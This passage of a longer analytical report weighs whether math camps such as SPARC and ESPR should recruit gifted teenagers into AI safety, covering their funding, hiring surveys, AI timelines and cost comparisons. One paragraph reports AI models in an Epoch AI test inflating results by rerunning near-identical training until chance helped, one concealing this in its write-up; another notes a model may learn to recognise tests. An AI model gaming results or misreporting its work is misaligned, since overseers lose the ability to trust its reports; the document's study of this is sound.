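The case for telling such people about the risks early is that many of them will work in AI anyway, and it is better if they think about the risks before their pay depends on what they conclude. A 16-year-old who has already thought about how advanced AI could cause serious harm might later choose a safety team, turn down a reckless employer, or object when a colleague wants to skip a test.

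The opposing view is that pupils may take away a different message from the one the camp intended. To explain why AI could be dangerous, an instructor has to explain why it could be extraordinarily powerful, and ambitious teenagers may find the power more interesting than the danger. They may leave camp believing that AI is the most important thing to work on, with friends who think so too. When they graduate, an AI company can offer them more money and computing power than a safety organization can, and they can justify joining it by telling themselves that careful people like them should be the ones to build AI.

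The three OpenAI founders were past school age before SPARC opened, so their careers show where AI companies find talent, but not whether a camp affects which fields talented people enter.

An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that without a camp, 2 of its 100 pupils would have gone into AI safety and 12 into building advanced AI. With the camp, the numbers are 7 and 20. The camp can truthfully report that it more than tripled the number of safety researchers, but it also added 8 developers. If each extra safety researcher does an amount of good *s* and each extra developer an amount of harm *h*, the camp's net effect is

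5*s* − 8*h*

This is positive only if *s* is more than 1.6 times *h*. If the camp had instead drawn its 5 safety researchers from the 12 would-be developers, leaving 7, the effect would be 5*s* + 5*h*, because the camp would have both added safety researchers and reduced the number of developers.

Both quantities depend on who would have had the job otherwise. If an AI company would have hired someone nearly as capable, one more developer does little harm. The same reasoning reduces the value of one more safety researcher, but by less if safety organizations struggle to fill their posts. People who think building advanced AI is beneficial, or at least harmless when careful companies do it, would put *h* at zero or below, so for them the problem disappears.

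The medalist counts give some idea of how many pupils would have gone into AI anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic together employed 53 of the roughly 9,000 people Das traced, or about 0.6 percent. This suggests few medalists of the past 25 years went to those companies, and a camp would have had plenty of room to increase the number. But most of those medalists chose their careers before either company was well known. Today's 16-year-olds hear about AI constantly, so a camp is less likely to be what first interests them in it, and the case for telling them about the risks is stronger than it was ten years ago.

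A camper who wants to reduce the risks from AI still has to decide where to work. Some people in the field think the most useful safety jobs are at the companies building the most powerful models, while others think taking one of those jobs helps the company develop its models faster.

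## SPARC: a math camp created with AI risk in mind

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a math camp that takes about 30 gifted high-school students each summer. Since 2012, it has tried to influence what its students go on to work on. It is the clearest example of AI safety advocates borrowing the math camp model, though they changed nearly everything except the kind of student.

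### How the camp began

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, lists five founders of SPARC. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were doctoral students in computer science at Berkeley and Stanford, and Yan Zhang was a doctoral student in mathematics at MIT. All three had competed at the IMO. The other two, Anna Salamon and Andrew Critch, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. Christiano has since become one of the best-known researchers in AI safety.

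Sources differ on when the camp started. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) describes it as three years old, which would mean it began in 2013. But Critch wrote *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* while planning the second camp, and he calls 2012 "the first running" there.

In a June 2012 post called *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed SPARC among the ways donors could "purchase AI risk reduction". The institute believed that making AI safe would require new mathematics. It wanted to reach young people because it thought they were more open to radical ideas, less committed to a career and better at inventing mathematics. The camp would cost roughly $30,000. It would have no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival),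 but the institute hoped to interest students in doing good efficiently.

One reader asked whether there was any reason to expect SPARC to work better than Ross or PROMYS. The institute replied that those camps taught different things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". A skeptic answered that the older camps had very good teachers, long experience and much more money, and asked why the institute shouldn't let those camps teach the students and then recruit some of the students a few years later.

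That would have been simpler, and nobody has compared the two approaches. But research on children who grew up near inventors offers some support for the institute's answer. Students at a number theory camp meet mathematicians, but not necessarily anyone who works on AI safety.

### What the students learn

The first camp lasted eight days. Critch described three aims for the teaching. Students would learn mathematical tools for large decisions, such as judging a public policy or a charity. They would learn to notice common biases in their own choices, including their choice of career. And they would practice working with other people, which included talking to strangers.

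Some of SPARC's classes would be unusual at Ross. Evan Chen, the Olympiad coach, was a SPARC student in 2013 and 2014. In *Things SPARC*, he describes taking technical classes on subjects such as Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, and a class on good posture. Another class had students work out why they kept avoiding something, such as exercise, and fix the cause. In a class on expanding comfort zones, he learned to climb trees.

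Zhang, who directs the camp, defended this mixture in a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Most of the students had already won Olympiads, so he thought they would gain less from a little more mathematics than from better social skills or more productive arguments. He also experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, who he said brought something the Olympiad students lacked.

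AI became a larger part of the camp over time. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded Steinhardt $88,050 over three years for the camp. In his proposal, which appears in the institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023), he promised to emphasize AI, correcting biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with "AI safety research as a primary consideration". Two classes would focus on how AI affects society.

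Together, the 2016 and 2017 camps had more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Christiano taught one called "Irresponsible Futurism", and Steinhardt taught machine learning. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, taught optimization, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. Students therefore met people who were building advanced AI, people who were worried about it, and some who were both.

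Zhang insisted the camp did not recruit. "We don't push the students to become EA [effective altruism]," he said. The instructors did not steer students toward AI either. In 2017 the camp made half of its classes optional, but students still filled them. The founders thought conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they scheduled time for these conversations.

### What the funders hoped for

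Open Philanthropy first supported SPARC in May 2016, with a grant of $304,000 over two years. The camp had spent about $90,000 in 2015, and its instructors were volunteers. The grant would pay for alumni events, travel, a reserve and half the salary of a logistics manager.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the camp, gave three main reasons for expecting it to do good. The students were unusually talented, and many had ranked near the top of national or international contests. Open Philanthropy thought very highly of several instructors, some of whom had a strong interest in effective altruism. People it knew who were familiar with the camp also praised it. Open Philanthropy hoped students would become more aware of effective altruism and of problems such as the risks from advanced AI.

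Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not easily assess what SPARC had achieved, because the camp was young and its students were still in high school. A camp could have talented students and admired teachers without changing anyone's plans, so the funder was taking a chance that the second and third premises of the argument were true.

Part of the case for the grant was that a manager would free Christiano and Steinhardt from logistics, giving them more time for research. If their research was as valuable as Open Philanthropy believed, this alone might have justified a good part of the grant, regardless of any effect on the students.

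The funder also listed five questions to ask SPARC later, four about the logistics manager and one about corporate fundraising. None was about what the students had gone on to do. That made sense for a grant largely about logistics, but the funder missed a chance to start collecting the evidence it said it lacked.

Open Philanthropy made three more grants to the camp. It renewed its support in 2018 and made its largest grant in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records the last grant.

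| Year | Amount | Period | Stated purpose or hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $304,000 | Two years | Awareness of effective altruism and its concerns, including risks from advanced AI |
| 2018 | $560,000 | Two years | Awareness of effective altruism and its concerns |
| 2022 | $700,000 | Two years | Projects and ideas related to effective altruism and to reducing global catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | $180,000 | Not stated | Operational support, as an "exit grant" |

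The four grants total $1,744,000. Open Philanthropy did not explain on the grant page why it was leaving, and an exit grant is not evidence that it thought the camp had failed. It may have lost interest in programs for school pupils, since the Atlas Fellowship, which it had also funded, was winding down by late 2023. It may equally have decided that SPARC could find other sponsors.

SPARC found other sponsors. It is now an independent nonprofit, and it scheduled its 2026 camp for July 22 to August 1 at a state university campus near San Francisco. The organizers appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Their appeal, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, puts the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 a year and reports $120,000 from quantitative trading firms. The organizers said they did not want these firms to be their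 only sponsors.

The trading firms have an awkward role at a camp that began as a way to reduce AI risk, because they want to hire the same students. A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets, and guests have come from Citadel and Anthropic. The AI safety classes have teachers who worked at BlueDot and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

### The European camp

CFAR started a European version, EuroSPARC, in 2016. Open Philanthropy provided $120,000 for an eight-day pilot with 10 instructors and about 20 students, or about $6,000 per student, including travel and pay for the instructors. It believed the camp would probably not take place that year without the grant. This time its follow-up questions included whether the students were a good group and whether they enjoyed the program. For CFAR's workshops, it went further and asked how many alumni had changed their plans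 because of them.

The organizers renamed the camp the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) the next year. Open Philanthropy later gave it $340,000 over two years. At the time, the camp lasted two weeks and took about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy hoped the camp would turn students toward problems the funder considered important. By July 2022, the funder's support had reached $510,000, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*.

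ESPR now belongs to FABRIC, an educational nonprofit in Prague that runs several camps a year in Europe and Asia. A different funder, Carina Initiatives, keeps them free to attend. ESPR's *FAQ* describes a ten-day program for about 30 students, with sessions on topics including cryptography, game theory, communication and AI. This description is much broader than the Future of Life Institute's, which in 2018 called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk". FABRIC runs a separate camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning, for people aged 16 to 21 who mainly want to study AI.

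### How SPARC differs from Ross and PROMYS

| | SPARC | Ross and PROMYS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 days in 2012, later two weeks, now about 10 days | Six weeks |
| Main subject | Reasoning and decisions, with some mathematics, science and AI | Number theory |
| Students | About 30 in total | About 60 first-year students at PROMYS and at each Ross site, plus returning students |
| Price | Free | $7,500 at Ross, with financial aid |
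| Returning students | Some return as students, counselors or staff | A regular path from student to counselor |
| Aim as described to families | Quantitative skills and ways to apply them | Learning to think like a mathematician |

The case for SPARC depends on whether it changes what students want to do and whom they know. The three-day camp in Italy is weak evidence that a short camp may be enough for that. SPARC's ten days of short classes are unlikely to make an Olympiad medalist much better at mathematics, and the founders did not design them to. At Ross, by comparison, a student can spend a week stuck on one problem.

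Like the older camps, SPARC has former students who return as staff. Chen came back as a counselor in 2015, and Ofer Grossman, another former student who joined the staff, proposed making half of the classes optional. The counselors at Ross and PROMYS all lead students toward mathematics by example, but at SPARC the people a few years ahead might be traders, founders, mathematicians or AI researchers, so their example leads students toward several different careers.

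The camps differ most in how fully they explain their aims. Ross and PROMYS want students to learn mathematics, and they tell families so. SPARC's 2026 home page offers talented high-schoolers a chance to "develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world". The page mentions causal modeling and cognitive science but not AI safety. The organizers do mention the AI safety classes in the appeal to donors. *SPARC applications are now live*, a LessWrong post by a former student, says that the founders set up the camp to interest math students in effective altruism and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that the camp's focus had since broadened.

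The founders and funders did not hide the original aim, which has been public since 2012. AI safety is only one part of the program, so leaving it off a short home page is not necessarily misleading. But a parent who read only that page would not learn that donors had paid for the camp partly in the hope of changing what students work on. Adding a sentence to say so might put off a few families, but it would inform parents and protect the camp from the charge that it recruits minors without telling them.

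### What is known about the alumni

SPARC's organizers say it has run every year since 2012. At about 30 students a year, that is roughly 450 places, filled by somewhat fewer people because some attended twice. The organizers also say that alumni have founded valuable companies and published notable research. They do not say how many have done so, or how many work on AI safety, which makes the claim even harder to interpret than PROMYS's figures.

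The examples Zhang gave in 2018 were all outside AI safety. A few alumni interested in AI had founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance, and others were running a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. He expected most of the camp's effects to be less tangible, and the oldest alumni were still in their early to mid-twenties.

Chen's account is more useful because he tried to list what had changed. He credited SPARC with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. His list has 12 items, including thinking in probabilities, guarding his time and having friends who like to discuss how to live well, but it doesn't mention AI. He also said that SPARC had made him more willing to take unconventional paths, such as essentially dropping out of high school to train for the IMO. So the camp may well have moved him further into contest mathematics.

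Chen's list cannot show what happened to the others. In 2018 he added a warning that the account had become much less accurate because his values and the camp had changed substantially. He had also attended as a student before the AI classes of 2016 and 2017.

The former student on LessWrong described an effect closer to what the founders wanted. Ambitious people working on interesting problems had been an abstract idea to the student, and meeting some at SPARC made it "real". This fits the theory that contact matters, but the student was already a frequent reader of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years. Students like this may choose SPARC because they are already interested in its ideas.

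ESPR has almost 400 alumni, and the vast majority are still at university or younger. Seven people named it as a main influence in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which is a noticeable number for such a small camp.

SPARC would need few successes to be worth its cost. It costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, plus whatever time the instructors donate. If it leads one student a year into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, that is the cost per recruit. A funder who thinks an exceptional researcher is worth millions would consider that a very good deal. But after 15 summers, nobody has published evidence showing whether SPARC produces zero, one or three such recruits a year.

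### A novel for Olympiad medalists

Sending mathematically gifted teenagers something to read is the cheapest way to reach them. In 2019, Mikhail Yagudin proposed giving Olympiad medalists *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He had oral agreements with the organizers of two contests, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg. About 650 contestants would receive the book, possibly with a leaflet about effective altruism or rationality. The total cost was $28,000, or about $43 per contestant.

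Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained why he recommended the grant. He said many of the most capable people he knew in the field had joined after reading the book, including some of the fund's managers and grantees. He thought it taught scientific reasoning unusually well because readers follow a character who forms hypotheses and drops them when they fail. He expected Olympiad winners to be highly intelligent and still free to change their plans. The students he had met at SPARC events had impressed him, which made him more optimistic.

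The first reason has the same flaw as a list of famous alumni. Habryka could see the readers who had joined his field, but not the hundreds of thousands who enjoyed the book and did nothing about AI. A book can still be worth $43 if it changes the plans of one reader in a thousand, but his evidence cannot show whether it does.

Critics objected that the fund had offered no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000. If the aim was to interest medalists in effective altruism, they argued, a book about it would be cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a talk would cost nothing. If the aim was to teach reasoning, they argued, Olympiad medalists were the people who least needed help. One critic thought that newcomers who saw the grant would lose faith in a movement whose members prided themselves on careful analysis.

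Habryka replied that he did not want to recruit the medalists into a movement, and that it would be wrong to try to persuade high-school students to join one. The organizers had read the novel and liked it, so they were happy to give it as a prize, whereas a book about effective altruism would look like advocacy. He also thought that contest winners often lacked the judgment the novel is meant to teach. His answer is reasonable on the choice of book but less convincing on cost, since he could offer only his own impressions of the book's effect on readers.

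He had also considered the recipients' age, writing that anyone trying to change the course of minors' lives should respect their autonomy and not put them under social pressure. He trusted the contest organizers to have safeguards. A book puts less pressure on teenagers than a residential camp does, because they can stop reading. He considered the team the weakest part of the proposal. He did not know Yagudin, but was reassured by his belief that the group was coordinating with SPARC and with the people who had printed the book in Russian. The organizer of the Russian printing later denied any such coordination.

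The Russian printing project later sent copies to Olympiad winners without money from the effective altruism movement. Its organizer eventually had contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had received the novel or books about AI risk, including more than 60 medalists from the international mathematics and informatics Olympiads. One IMO medalist said the novel had helped bring them into AI safety. Another doubted that medalists were a useful audience and saw no value in sending the novel to potential researchers. The 1,500 had received one follow-up email, about the Atlas Fellowship, which led a couple of the students to become fellows. Nobody had found time to follow up further.

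## Whether AI safety needs these abilities, and whether the recruits would arrive in time

SPARC grew partly out of a belief that making AI safe would take new mathematics. Most AI safety jobs now involve experiments on existing AI models, and employers describe shortages that selecting recruits by a mathematics test would do little to fix. AI has also become very good at mathematics, and it may change far more before a 13-year-old whom a talent search finds in 2027 finishes studying.

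### What employers ask for

MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about ten weeks, has twice interviewed people in the field about whom they want to hire. In early 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They sorted researchers into three types, though many experienced people fit more than one.

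| Type | Work | How employers recognize a good one | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Devises new lines of research that link theory to experiment | Weeks of conversation with several experts | Low |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and learns from each what to try next | Papers, code and timed programming tests | Highest at AI companies and small organizations |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and explains the work to others | Management experience | Highest at organizations of 10 to 30 people |

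In the comments below the report, yams said many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Most small organizations had formed around one founder's ideas and did not want a second person with a competing vision.

Mathematics contests probably select best for Iterators. If two applicants get the same score on a programming test, yams and colleagues would prefer the one who finished sooner, and the early rounds of a contest reward the same speed. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence would also be enough to find Connectors, but most did not. A test score at 13 is of very little use for identifying Amplifiers.

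MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They complained most about a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors, so even organizations with money to spend turn away promising people and hire those who need little supervision. They found "research taste" the hardest skill to develop, meaning the ability to choose promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

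The interviewees wanted people in policy jobs to have worked in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how regulators act. The work also requires getting along with opponents and accepting partial wins. MATS held fewer interviews about policy, so the evidence here is more limited.

Other surveys had similar results. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the hardest hires as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could take charge of a project straight away. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to strengthen the field now would be to find more Amplifiers.

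Young researchers, by contrast, are arriving in large numbers, and many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). A camp that produced more applicants of the same kind would mostly increase competition for the same places.

One finding in the same review helps the case for recruiting exceptional teenagers. Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. They may have too few good applicants, in which case a few outstanding recruits would be welcome. But they may also be rejecting good people by mistake. Some receive thousands of applications and can spend only minutes on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

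All these surveys measure what existing organizations want now. One commenter on the 2024 report thought asking organizations how many Connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Kidd's colleagues warned the same commenter, who was interested in teenagers, that today's pupils will enter the job market of the future. Opinion had begun to shift by late 2025, when most of the technical organizations MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

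A recruiter therefore can't choose 13-year-olds to fit a particular job. Choosing for general ability is safer, and SMPY's high scorers did well in law, medicine and business as well as science. This argument is a reasonable defense of the fourth premise, but it is weaker than the claim SPARC's early supporters made. It treats mathematical talent as a sign of general ability, and other people with that ability, such as a gifted debater or the editor of a school newspaper, may suit some of the unfilled jobs better.

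### How AI safety differs from mathematics

Mathematics is unusually well suited to finding talent early, because mathematicians largely agree on what the problems are and what counts as an answer. The syllabus is also settled, so a pupil who has mastered algebra at 11 can start on number theory, and any mathematician could suggest what to study next. An IMO grader from one country can mark a proof from another, and both countries will usually accept the score.

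AI safety has much less of this. Suppose a researcher finds that a model lies less often in tests after a new kind of training. The training may have made the model more honest or taught it to recognize tests. Two experienced colleagues could disagree about which experiment would show the difference, and about whether it is worth the next three months of work. Nobody has a list of correct answers to consult, and some of the Connectors' theories about advanced AI make no predictions that anyone can check yet.

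The difference affects teaching as well as selection. Ross can put a college-student counselor in charge of a group of first-years because the counselor can already tell whether a proof works. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors develop mainly by arguing with a wide range of people in the field, who have little time. A camp that tried to teach research taste to 60 pupils would need the senior researchers whom employers cannot find. MATS prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there", because ten weeks is too short for much else.

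Young people have less to learn before doing something new in a young field. In the comments, yams compared AI safety with a period in physics when, in a phrase usually credited to Paul Dirac, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". If that is right, a clever 20-year-old could be useful quickly, but much of the work also doesn't require a one-in-10,000 mind. A field with a long list of straightforward experiments may gain more from 50 competent people and someone to manage them than from one prodigy.

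Prodigies may also be harder to place. Several interviewees at growing organizations told MATS that people with strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise, and that they would choose someone who could cooperate for the jobs they were filling. This is only an impression, and the interviewees were speaking of adults, but it lends some support to SPARC's choice to spend class time on social skills instead of more mathematics.

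### What AI progress does to mathematical talent

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, saturated. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on it, compared with about 5 percent for the best model when the tier opened in July 2025.

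Hardly anyone expected AI to progress this quickly in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers guessed when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but even he had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

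Mathematical talent may be losing its value. Contests and camp applications reward people who can solve a clearly stated problem, and a model can now do this faster and at very low cost. Programming is changing in a similar way. The organizations that MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. The interviews took place in late 2025, so this would happen between 2027 and 2030, before someone who attends a camp next summer could finish college.

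The opposing argument is that good judgment becomes more valuable when problem-solving takes little time. In a hypothetical project, carrying out the work takes 80 hours, and deciding what to do and checking the results takes 20. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 2, deciding and checking make up 20 of the remaining 22 hours.

| | Hours before AI | Gain in output | Hours with AI | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
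| Ordinary researcher | 80 + 20 = 100 | – | 2 + 20 = 22 | – |
| Twice as fast at carrying out work | 40 + 20 = 60 | 67% | 1 + 20 = 21 | 5% |
| Twice as fast at deciding and checking | 80 + 10 = 90 | 11% | 2 + 10 = 12 | 83% |

An employer who should have preferred the faster worker before AI should much prefer the one with better judgment once AI is available. The two arguments concern different abilities, so both can be right.

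Some evidence suggests that AI still needs this kind of supervision. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a new method for training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch then compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for the extra time its own method took. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

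Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and one did not mention this in its write-up. Epoch's researchers had to check everything. Newer models scored higher but still fell short of the human paper, which was probably in their training data. The test covers only one research problem, so the models might have done better on another.

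Mathematics is easier to check than AI research, because a proof is right or wrong and software can often confirm it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that recent successes in automated research have come on narrow tasks where success is similarly easy to verify. Much of AI safety work is harder to verify, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be a poor judge of whether another model is honest.

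Experience seems to matter a great deal for supervising AI. MATS Research reports that senior engineers notice and correct a model's badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite the result. The seniors developed their judgment over years of the junior work that AI is now taking over, and nobody yet knows how a 17-year-old recruit will acquire it instead.

A math camp might help a little. A Ross student who spends six weeks on statements that may be false learns to distrust a plausible claim and look for a counterexample. That habit would have helped anyone reading the two models' write-ups. But spotting a lucky training run also takes statistics and some experience of failed experiments, which number theory does not provide. No study has measured whether camp alumni are better at it.

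Judgment may not stay scarce for long either. In late November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities used in AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. For the judgment of a pupil who is 13 today to be useful, human judgment would have to keep its value until the 2040s.

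### When the recruits would start work

A 13-year-old found by a talent search in 2027 will start college in about 2032, finish in 2036 and complete a five-year doctorate in 2041. A 17-year-old who attends a camp in the summer of 2027, with one year of school left, will finish college in 2032 and could have a doctorate in 2037. Either could save a year or two by skipping a grade, and some people do useful research before they graduate. Even so, the camper is unlikely to work full time before about 2030.

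An experienced engineer or someone who graduated this year could take a fellowship and start a job in 2028. According to yams and colleagues, a good technical researcher from another field may need six months or more to catch up.

Whether a start in 2032 or 2041 is too late depends on how fast AI improves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, give one of the fastest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

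They changed their minds largely because of a report from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

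Several projections extend recent trends. One, based on how good AI is at choosing research directions, reaches the threshold between July and September 2027. Another, based on how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work, reaches it in the middle of 2028. The projections roughly agree, but most rely on information about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

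In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He argues that Anthropic has probably also increased the computing power it gives to experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts what the staff reported. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their team, which implies that AI makes each of them only about 1.3 times faster.

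Tadepalli's other objection matters more for recruitment. METR's report does not address the possibility that AI might excel at AI research but still struggle in fields where data are hard to collect. If that happens, people could remain useful in policy, management and some kinds of safety work for years after AI surpasses them at AI research.

Older forecasts expected much slower progress. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was almost 30 years too late, which is a reason to expect this earlier than such surveys predict. Todd found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies underestimated progress over the past 18 months, and that what those leaders promised in 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months. But most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect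 on economic growth and employment by now. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast. A recruiter of teenagers can agree with the fast forecasters about the direction while betting that progress will be slower.

### Teenagers compared with graduates and mid-career recruits

A crude calculation shows how much the forecast matters. It assumes that a recruit's work has the same value every year until AI makes human safety research unnecessary or ineffective, and that everyone retires at 65. The table gives the years of useful work from four people recruited in 2027, using the start dates above. The 2035 column uses a date between the fast and slow forecasts.

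| Recruit | Starts work | Human research matters until 2028 | Until 2035 | Until 2047 | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old, after a doctorate | 2041 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 17-year-old, after college | 2032 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 43 |
| 22-year-old graduate | 2028 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 42 |
| 40-year-old engineer | 2028 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 24 |

If human research stops mattering in 2028, none of these people helps, and funding current researchers would do more good. If human research matters until 2035, the graduate provides more than twice as much work as the camper, and the 13-year-old provides none. The camper provides nearly as much work as the graduate only under the slowest forecasts.

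Few people are certain of one date, so a funder would have to weight each column by how likely its date is. A funder who gave the four dates chances of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent would expect about 9 years of work from the graduate, 7 each from the camper and the engineer, and 5 from the 13-year-old. On these figures, even a funder who sees a 50 percent chance of AI arriving in 2027 could value the camper about four-fifths as much as the graduate.

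That result overstates the case for recruiting the camper, because well over half of those 7 years come from the 10 percent chance that human research keeps its value indefinitely. If AI develops that slowly, recruiters can wait. The 17-year-old will be at college in 2029, where a student group could reach her at lower cost, and by then recruiters will know more about which skills the field lacks. Reaching her at 17 is worth the extra effort only if she would otherwise go to a trading firm or an AI company, or if two more years of thinking about AI safety would make her much better at it.

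Counting every year equally also favors the young. An engineer who has led teams for 15 years can supervise others from the start, and a lack of supervisors prevents organizations from hiring more juniors. A camper who starts work in 2032 would not have that much experience until 2047. If one manager allows organizations to employ five more researchers, as yams suggested in the comments, the engineer's 7 years before 2035 could be worth far more than the camper's 3.

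Experienced people are hard to recruit, though. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations looking for senior managers mostly find juniors who care about the mission or seniors who do not. Early recruitment might produce people with both the experience and the commitment, but probably not before the 2040s. Barnes found that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course on AI can be enough for many jobs outside technical research. A program for people in their late twenties could therefore fill some of the gaps by 2028.

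Lifland and colleagues want companies to agree to a pause or slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. If that happened, their forecast would no longer apply. Safety researchers would gain years to work, and governments would need people to design the rules and check compliance. A ten-year pause would give today's 17-year-olds time to finish college and spend several years on the problem, while today's 13-year-olds would be just out of college.

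## What an AI safety program could copy, and how it could test itself

The older programs and the research on them suggest six practices for an AI safety program. Organizers have followed several of these for years and believe in them, but nobody has tested them against alternatives.

| Practice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Select by hard, unhurried problems | Custom |
| Search beyond well-known schools and rich countries | Experiments, though with other kinds of program |
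| Bring alumni back as counselors | Custom |
| Stay in contact for several years | Custom, plus one experiment that found no clear benefit |
| Tell applicants and parents the program's aim | Ethics |
| Leave entry open to late starters | Follow-up studies of careers |

### Finding and choosing pupils

Take-home problems like the ones Ross gives applicants resemble the work at a camp, but nobody has compared them with a timed contest, and AI models can now solve them. A program could keep them and add a half-hour video call in which the applicant tries a variation on one of the problems.

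An AI safety program also needs some problems without a clear right answer. One might describe an experiment in which a model lied less after training, and ask applicants what else could explain the result. Readers will disagree about these answers more than they do about proofs, so they should record a separate mark for each part of the application and later check which marks predicted anything. LSE EA, a student effective altruism group, did this for its fellowship. Its application scores moderately predicted how engaged people became, but higher marks for writing were associated with less engagement.

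The case for searching widely is stronger. Universal testing in Florida found many gifted children whom adults had overlooked, and a trial with older students also supports a wide search. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen gave high-achieving African candidates for graduate school a mentor and help with the cost of applying. The share who enrolled in Europe or North America nearly doubled from 16 percent. However, candidates competitive for master's degrees received more offers, mostly unfunded, but were no more likely to enroll. A camp that admits a pupil from Lagos should therefore expect to pay for the flight and the visa.

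Online courses avoid the travel. One 16-year-old in Agarwal and Gaule's Olympiad trial lived on the Philippine island of Mindanao, two or three days by ferry from the national training in Manila. When Leaf, a British program that helps able teenagers explore how to do good, opened its online courses internationally, it received applications from more than 90 countries. But the share of accepted pupils who enrolled fell from 92 to 84 percent, which Leaf blames on time zones.

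### Alumni, later contact and late starters

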